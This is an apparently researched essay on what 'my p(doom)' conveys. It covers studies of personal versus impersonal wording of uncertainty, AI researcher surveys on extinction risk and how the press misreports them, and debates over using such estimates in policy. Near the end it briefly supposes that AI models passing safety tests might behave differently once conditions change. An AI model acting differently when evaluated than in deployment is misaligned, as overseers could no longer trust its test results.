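Løhre and Teigen (2023), in *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, asked how people judge leaders who admit uncertainty but still make a decision. In their first study, 259 people in Britain and Ireland read about a chief executive choosing between two projects and a health minister choosing how to fight resistant bacteria. Each leader said that the better option was either quite certain or quite uncertain, using either personal wording ("I am quite certain") or impersonal wording ("It is quite certain"). Participants rated the leaders' competence from 1 to 7.

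Uncertain leaders scored 4.69 on average if they said "it is quite uncertain" but only 3.82 if they said "I am quite uncertain". Among leaders who claimed to be certain, the pronoun made no significant difference. A second study with 632 people found a smaller gap between the uncertain leaders, 4.10 against 3.58, and again none between the certain ones. A third, with 221 people, found no significant effect of the pronoun. When Løhre and Teigen pooled these results with those of a smaller study, "it is" had an advantage of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.74. The effect is probably real, but its size is quite unclear.

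People may think that a leader who is personally unsure should have found out more before choosing. The third study gives this some support, since leaders who responded to their uncertainty by gathering more information scored 5.22, against 4.38 for those who chose without doing so. *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, an early report by Løhre and Teigen on some of the same data, found that participants thought new information was more likely to make a leader certain if the leader had said "I am uncertain", and more likely to leave the uncertainty unchanged if it had been expressed with "it is". Listeners might similarly expect more research to change Ana's p(doom) but not "the probability of doom", though the same research would bear on both.

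The personal wording can also make a speaker seem more honest. In a fourth study, 187 people compared a manager who said "it is uncertain" with one who said "I am uncertain". On a scale from 1 (definitely the "it is" manager) to 7 (definitely the "I am" manager), with 4 as neutral, the average was 3.44 for which manager seemed more competent and 5.20 for which seemed more honest. The personal wording's gain in honesty was therefore larger than its loss in competence. Since trust depends on both, these studies don't show which wording makes people trust a speaker more.

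Managers seem to have noticed the risk to their reputations. In the fifth study, of 301 people with management experience, 62 percent said they would rather tell others "it is uncertain" than "I am uncertain", but 63 percent preferred "I am certain" to "it is certain". Ana, by contrast, presents the doubt as her own when she retreats to "my p(doom)". The studies suggest that this should make her seem more honest and perhaps a little less competent.

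### Does the personal wording make people seem to disagree less?

A short task in Juanchich and colleagues' first experiment comes closest to the question of whether Ana and Ben still disagree. The 212 participants read forecasts from two television channels that gave different probabilities of rain. Some participants saw both forecasts in the personal wording, and others saw both in the impersonal wording. All of them rated the forecasters' disagreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

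The researchers had expected the personal wording to reduce perceived disagreement because it sounds more subjective. Perceived disagreement was 3.70 for the personal forecasts and 3.64 for the impersonal ones, a difference well within chance. Their reported statistics are compatible with the personal wording reducing perceived disagreement by at most about a quarter of a point. These listeners therefore heard about as much disagreement with either wording, as one would expect if people count conflicting credences as a disagreement.

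However, the result is less decisive than it looks, because the participants may have ignored the pronoun. A forecaster's job is to talk about the weather, so a viewer will take even a forecast beginning with "I am" as a claim about rain, much as people often take "I think it will rain" as one. The experiment did not include a statement that was plainly about the forecaster's own state of mind, such as an answer to "how confident do you feel?"

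Other tasks in the same experiment suggest that people often choose a pronoun because someone else has just used it. Participants had to contradict a speaker who was certain, or not certain, that a student would pass her exam. When the speaker said "I am", 64 percent replied with "I am", and when the speaker said "it is", 70 percent replied with "it is". People also copied the pronoun when they agreed with the speaker. So when Ana says "my p(doom) is 20 percent" and Ben answers "mine is 2 percent", he may just be copying her wording. Once one person gives a personal figure, others may do the same without deciding to withdraw any claim about AI.

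### From football to doom

None of these experiments was about AI or used the phrase "my p(doom)". The nearest wording is "my probability is", which Kahneman and Tversky mentioned in 1982 without offering data on it. "I think there is an 80% probability" also combines a personal beginning with the word "probability", and people rated it among the most subjective of the eight sentences about rain. "My p(doom)" probably sounds at least as subjective, because "my" marks the figure as the speaker's own.

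"My p(doom)" may also be useful because it lets people give a low probability as a personal opinion. People prefer "I am" when an outcome is likely, and "I am 20 percent sure that AI will destroy us" sounds odd because "sure" suggests that the speaker leans towards expecting it. "My p(doom) is 20 percent" avoids this problem, and the wording works as well at 2 percent as at 90. Some people may therefore use it for convenience, without meaning to back away from a claim.

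The results on competence may not carry over well to numerical probabilities. The leaders in those studies said they were uncertain, which draws attention to their doubts. Løhre and Teigen note that a figure like "a 25% probability" draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen. When Ana says 20 percent, she is giving a warning, and few listeners would take it as indecision.

The stakes are also very different. The health minister's decision about resistant bacteria was the most serious one in the leadership studies, and the gap in perceived competence between certain and uncertain leaders was about twice as large there as for the chief executive in the first study (0.75 points against 0.39). People might be less tolerant of uncertainty when lives are at risk, but the two stories differed in other ways too. The treatment experiment is also a poor guide, because people in it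 wanted a figure of 60 or 69 percent before they would act, whereas Ana and Ben are arguing about whether to act on 20 percent or 2 percent.

People might also take "the probability of doom" to be about chance more readily than the philosophy suggests. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on how people express uncertainty, people can treat the probability of a one-off event, such as a candidate winning an election, as the strength of the causes working for or against it. The review suggests that this may be close to how people think of chances in daily life. A listener who hears Ana's claim this way would think she had measured how strongly the world is tending towards catastrophe, so "my p(doom)" would be a useful correction.

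Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively regard moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself is very certain. Such listeners might be more impressed by Ana's 20 percent than by someone who was sure of doom or safety. But the finding is about the speaker's confidence and not directly about pronouns. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on helping users deal with uncertainty in long answers, reports that chatbot researchers have begun to vary whose perspective a statement of uncertainty comes from. However, people may not take "I'm not sure" from a chatbot as they would from a researcher.

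Researchers could easily test this directly by giving people the same 20 percent figure as "my p(doom) is", "I think the probability of doom is" or "the probability of doom is", and attributing it either to a researcher who had studied AI risk for years or to an engineer like Carla. They could then ask participants whether a second speaker who says 2 percent disagrees, and whether they would support halting the training of very large models. The personal version would almost certainly sound more subjective, since that effect was about a full point on a four-point scale. Its effect on support for a halt is much harder to predict, because people may also find the wording that sounds more like an opinion more convincing when it comes from an expert.

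## What happens when personal estimates are surveyed, reported and used in policy?

Ben can ask Ana what she means by 20 percent, but most people come across such figures in headlines and policy papers and never get to ask. Before the figures appear there, somebody has collected hundreds of personal estimates, averaged them and put the result into a sentence, and the meaning can change at each step.

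### The questions behind the figures

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey. 2,778 researchers took part, about 15 percent of those the group had written to, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The group repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

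Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about catastrophe. One read "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ...". Another added "within the next 100 years". The third replaced "future AI advances" in the first version with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, has asked about narrower outcomes. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar writes that 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records on other questions) worked on their forecasts from June to October. The institute's latest survey on catastrophe ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The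 survey's panel made separate catastrophe forecasts for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for one where it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

The table gives the *median* answers. To find a median, you sort the answers from lowest to highest and take the middle one.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
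| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control, no deadline | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe by 2100, after rapid progress | 10% |

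The 2026 figures cover different outcomes from doom as Ana and Ben define it. They would include a plague that killed a tenth of humanity, even if everyone else recovered, but not a permanent AI takeover that killed no one.

The 10 percent figure for loss of control is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more probable than AI catastrophe in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent was inconsistent, but the figure evidently depends on the wording. AI Impacts therefore concludes only that the median researcher puts the risk at 5 percent or more.

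The format of the answer may matter even more. AI Impacts mentions a study in which people gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower when they had to answer in the form "1 in X", after reading examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The group doubts that its own respondents who answered 5 percent had a tiny probability in mind, since they could easily have entered 0 or 1. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that they would have given a similar probability in the "1 in X" format.

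Respondents also divided 100 percent probability among five possible effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from "Extremely good" to "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst effect was again 5 percent. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a play-money market on whether that median will exceed 5 percent in the next survey. A bet that it will can pay out, unlike a bet on extinction itself, because it depends on researchers' survey answers.

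### How "the median respondent" became "there is a 5% chance"

Thousands of researchers separately gave their credences in the survey. At least half gave 5 percent or more, and between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave 10 percent or more. These results describe what the researchers believed, and would be true even if doom were impossible. But the headline of Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* makes it sound as if they had worked out a probability together. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) and the video accompanying The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* have similar headlines. All three attribute the figure to scientists or a survey, but present it as a probability that the scientists agree on.

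The headlines also left out "disempowerment". AI Impacts warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading simplification, because some respondents wrote comments about other terrible outcomes and the survey can't show how much of the 5 percent was for extinction itself.

Some reports also got the statistics wrong. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls 5 percent the "mean prediction", but the mean for the 100-year question was about 14 percent. The Independent reported that 48 percent of participants saw a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That figure seems to come from a sentence by Grace and colleagues about the optimists alone, 48 percent of whom gave *at least* 5 percent. Headlines gave the exact percentage even though Katja Grace, who led the survey, had told New Scientist that the "general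 belief in a non-minuscule risk" was much more telling, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*.

Campaigners sometimes word these estimates more carefully than journalists do. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that 48 percent of respondents to the 2022 survey "thought there was at least a 10 percent chance" of an extremely bad outcome, which describes what respondents believed. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* introduces its subject by reporting that Hinton "has said there's a 10–20% chance" of extinction within three decades. Readers can't tell from this that he reached the figure by deferring to people less worried than himself.

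Forecasting researchers can make a similar slip. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. *Introducing LEAP* reported the result as the average expert thinking there was a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that predicting the panel's votes is different from estimating the probability of rapid progress. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, should answer 23 while having a credence of zero in rapid progress. The two numbers are sure to match only if all the panelists will choose the same description and be right.

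### Whose credence is the average?

The average of Ana's 20 percent and Ben's 2 percent is 11 percent, which neither of them believes. A median may be somebody's actual answer, but the middle person on one question is usually not the middle person on the next, so "the median expert" is not someone with a consistent set of opinions. Suppose three people consider two kinds of doom:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment only | Either | Neither |
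|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Person 2 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Person 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Each person's estimates are coherent. But a journalist who turned the medians into probability claims would write that there is no chance of extinction, no chance of disempowerment and a 10 percent chance of one or the other. Means avoid this problem. Here they are about 3 percent for extinction, 3 percent for disempowerment, 7 percent for either and 93 percent for neither. But a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot, which is why the researchers' mean was almost three times their median.

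Going from "the average researcher gave 5 percent" to "the probability is 5 percent" requires a reason to think that the average is close to what the evidence supports. The usual reason is that people's errors cancel. If the evidence supports a definite figure, and each researcher misses it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the mean of n independent answers has a standard deviation of 20/√n. For 2,778 researchers, that is about 0.4 points.

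This depends on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the mean is

20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.25 this is about 10 points for 2,778 researchers. Surveying a million more would hardly reduce it, and wouldn't reduce a bias that everyone shares at all. AI researchers read many of the same papers and hear one another's estimates, and the survey questions don't ask for independent impressions, so some answers probably reflect other people's opinions.

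An average is also mathematically guaranteed to have a smaller squared error than the estimates in it have on average. If there is no catastrophe, the 11 percent has a squared error of 0.0121, while Ana's and Ben's squared errors average 0.0202. If there is one, the figures are 0.7921 and 0.8002. But this would hold even if they had picked their numbers at random, so it gives no reason to think that 11 percent is close to what the evidence supports. An average also can't exceed the highest estimate in it, although two people with independent evidence may both have reason to go higher than that once they share their evidence.

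The results also depend on who is asked. The median AI researcher gave 5 percent and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. At a February 2026 meeting of people who work on existential risk, the 59 attendees who made their answers public gave a median of 25 percent to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Worried people may be more likely to join such a group, or to answer a survey. AI Impacts has faced criticism for its survey, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Its best reply is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This makes it unlikely that activists produced the result, but people who have hardly considered a question may not provide good evidence about it.

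Experts' other forecasts provide a partial check on their estimates of catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance to AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6 percent for the first year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month. One surprise doesn't discredit a panel, but if experts generally underestimate the speed of AI progress, their estimates of catastrophe may also be too low, since they think rapid progress makes catastrophe several times as likely.

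AI Impacts doesn't consider the researchers' forecasts highly reliable. It defends asking for them by pointing out that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried. A survey of credences is the right evidence against that claim, and using it this way requires no argument about pooling the estimates.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to basing laws on such estimates, whether individual or pooled, though not to forecasting catastrophe as an academic exercise. They think a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that none of the ways of justifying a probability works for these estimates.

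An insurer can estimate your risk of a car accident *inductively*, from the records of similar drivers. AI catastrophe has no suitable set of past events to estimate from. People have used the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as precedents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that neither bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A *deductive* estimate relies on a trusted model. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and calculating how much dust a large one would throw up. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

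Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

A good track record on other questions wouldn't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never reports less than 1 percent, and so could overstate some risks ten thousandfold. Yet if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be confident that F would get the better squared-error score.

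The number is this large partly because F and G forecast different events, most of which aren't rare. If both forecast the same 1,000 rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, about five should happen, but G's forecasts imply ten. Exaggerating rare risks is therefore easier to detect than the example suggests. Finding a thousand events that resemble an AI catastrophe is much harder, so the argument depends on the lack of comparable cases.

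They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and stating a high p(doom) can show loyalty to a community. They acknowledge reasons to suspect underestimates too, but set these aside because the people citing the numbers are the ones who want restrictions. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, instead of relying on such numbers.

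In a published reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that words are worse than numbers because "negligible" means different things to different people. He adds that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, and he asks by how much. A reader commenting under the essay argued that if the risk is so uncertain, governments should also want policies that would help if it turns out to be *high*.

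Hickman gives an example of how numbers can clarify a disagreement. Someone puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million. They see a 1 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it did. These figures are inconsistent, because they imply that the probability of such an attack followed by extinction is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total. The error supports Hickman's point, because nobody could have caught it if the person had only said "negligible".

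Hickman's other evidence is that Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 70 percent probability on February 11, 2022, when some commentators were still dismissing the idea. Russia invaded 13 days later. This evidence is less relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where there are many similar events to learn from.

They are right that a figure like Ana's carries no authority without an explanation. But a government that leaves AI alone is also relying on a guess about the risk, so their argument doesn't make inaction neutral. As AI Impacts puts it, policy decisions are implicitly big bets on guesses about the future.

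Many decisions, such as whether to pass a law, depend on how much the action would reduce p(doom) rather than on p(doom) itself. Suppose Ana thinks a law would lower the probability of doom from 20 to 19 percent, and Ben thinks it would lower it from 2 to 0.5 percent. If doom would be a loss of 1,000 units, the law is worth 10 units by Ana's estimates and 15 by Ben's. If the law costs 12 units, Ben should vote for it and Ana against it, though her p(doom) is ten times his. A commenter on AI Snake Oil, the blog that carried the essay, points out that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no baseline of what would happen if nobody did anything, because the companies that create the danger also try to make their products controllable.

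### A figure that nothing can correct

The Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong* argues that when someone gives AI a 15 percent probability of wiping out humanity, the figure sounds like a statement about the world but only measures the speaker's confidence. Television viewers naturally take it for an estimate of how likely the event is.

The essay contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to estimate how many children died before the age of six. If he had doubled his figure, the next year's records would have exposed the mistake. Nothing comparable can expose a mistaken p(doom), because if someone says 30 percent and all goes well, the outcome is consistent with the 70 percent chance they gave it.

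This argument proves less than it seems to. One dry day can't refute a 30 percent chance of rain either, and a fact about the speaker can still be informative about the world, just as you can learn the temperature of a room from the reading on a good thermometer. The essay's more convincing point is that nobody has been able to test the speaker's judgment in anything like these conditions.

The essay recommends making testable claims, such as that models which pass safety tests will behave differently once conditions change. Ana would then drop her 20 percent estimate and defend her prediction about the laboratory's test of today's training methods. Ben could eventually show that her prediction was wrong. The essay concedes that such findings alone don't settle how much to spend on AI safety rather than on preventing pandemics. But it argues that governments already act without a headline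 probability, by funding several approaches, preferring cheap and reversible measures, and setting thresholds for observable harm.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes keeping probability estimates but asking for more than one. He imagines a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

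You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence *for* a star has a strength of 1/6. Lohn calls this *Belief*. You also know that two sides are blank, which leaves four that could have a star, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two is your ignorance of the other three sides. For a probability, you might assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, and say 1/3. (If you assumed instead that each unseen side was equally likely to have a star or be blank, you would get 5/12. The evidence doesn't tell you which assumption to make.)

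Lohn writes such a state of evidence as three numbers that add up to 1, for certainty of a catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C / (C + N). Ana's 20 percent could then stand for very different opinions:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, if she thinks the evidence is complete | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
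| Ana, if she thinks there is hardly any | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1% | 96% | 20% |
| Ben, if he thinks half of it is in | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1% | 51% | 2% |

In the last two rows, Ana and Ben agree on how strong the case for doom is. They disagree about the case against it and about how much is unknown. Neither could have learned this from "20 percent" and "2 percent". Lohn suggests that a similar disagreement might explain the gap in a 2023 study, where skeptics gave a probability of 0.1 percent and worried experts gave 25 percent.

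Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent are ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32 percent, because either expert's evidence would be enough to establish a catastrophe. If the remainders are instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts' agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the other 0.29 is conflict. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2 percent. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent.

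The method still needs a starting probability. The 4.2 percent is also what ordinary probability theory gives if both experts started at 50 percent and each then found evidence against catastrophe. If they had started at 5 percent, each would have found evidence for catastrophe, and the same two figures would combine to about 46 percent.

Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts may be no better at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability. These measures also don't always settle what to do. If a law is worth passing only when doom is at least 10 percent likely, a Belief of 1 percent and a Plausibility of 96 percent don't show whether to pass it. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. Ana would then say "20 percent, but I have very little evidence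 either way", which is more useful than the number alone.

### Should people give a p(doom) at all?

Some of the people most worried about AI want to stop using the term "p(doom)". King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that it is ambiguous, puts off ordinary listeners, and has come to signal membership in a subculture. Campaigners persuaded the public to worry about nuclear war and climate change without leading with probabilities. King would tell a general audience "It's risky", and would give a number only to people used to probabilities, after defining the outcome. This may well be more persuasive, but a listener who hears only that AI is risky doesn't learn how likely the speaker thinks a catastrophe is.

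Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, also dislikes the question. In 2008 he advised against using non-numerical methods to produce numerical probabilities. He has since suggested instead asking people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, which would show what Ana and Ben want done. Critics on LessWrong replied that it isn't clear whose policy he means, that several partial measures might work together, and that policies reduce a risk more often than they eliminate it. Some of these critics would therefore need a probability to answer his question.

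Another LessWrong writer called p(doom) a dumb meme, partly because it hides what people have learned. Suppose a pessimist started at 99 percent and dropped to 90 after reading about a promising safety technique. His odds of doom fell from 99:1 to 9:1, so his evidence favors safety by a factor of 11. If Ana rose from 5 percent to 20, her evidence favors doom. Anyone who compared only their current figures would think the pessimist had the worse news. The writer would rather ask people why they changed their minds.

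The same writer thinks p(doom) encourages fatalism because it frames the future as something to bet on rather than decide. A person might have a low p(doom) only because they expect humanity to be careful, but listeners might take it as a reason not to bother. Stating a condition would help, as in "2 percent if governments regulate AI strictly, 30 percent if they don't". Others replied that most individuals can barely affect the outcome, so they can forecast it much as they would forecast an election in which they have one vote.

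The host of *Doom Debates*, an online show that asks every guest for a p(doom), partly agreed. If everyone were between 10 and 90 percent, he wrote, arguing over the exact figure would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90 percent and Ball's was below 0.1 percent, and the host thought this explained most of their disagreement over policy. Moving from Ball's figure to Tegmark's would take evidence about 9,000 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Even rough estimates are useful for showing a gap that large, though they are less useful for telling 30 percent from 50.

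A range may therefore be enough. One forum user recommends "somewhere between X and Y percent" for anyone without a well-tested figure, since words like "unlikely" are even vaguer. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies only on a lower limit. It argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions and urgent research. Ana and Ben could both accept that argument and still disagree about how expensive the precautions should be.

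Other people keep the exact figure and show how they reached it. *My p(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why* gives 11 reasons why doom might not happen, such as that very capable AI isn't coming soon or that intelligence leads to moral goodness. For doom to happen, all 11 have to be false. If each had a 72 percent probability of being false, independently of the others, the probability of doom would be 0.72¹¹, or 2.7 percent. Raising each probability to 80 percent, a modest change of opinion, would give 8.6 percent. The decimals in 2.76 therefore mean very little, but a reader who disagrees with the estimate can say which of the 11 steps is wrong.
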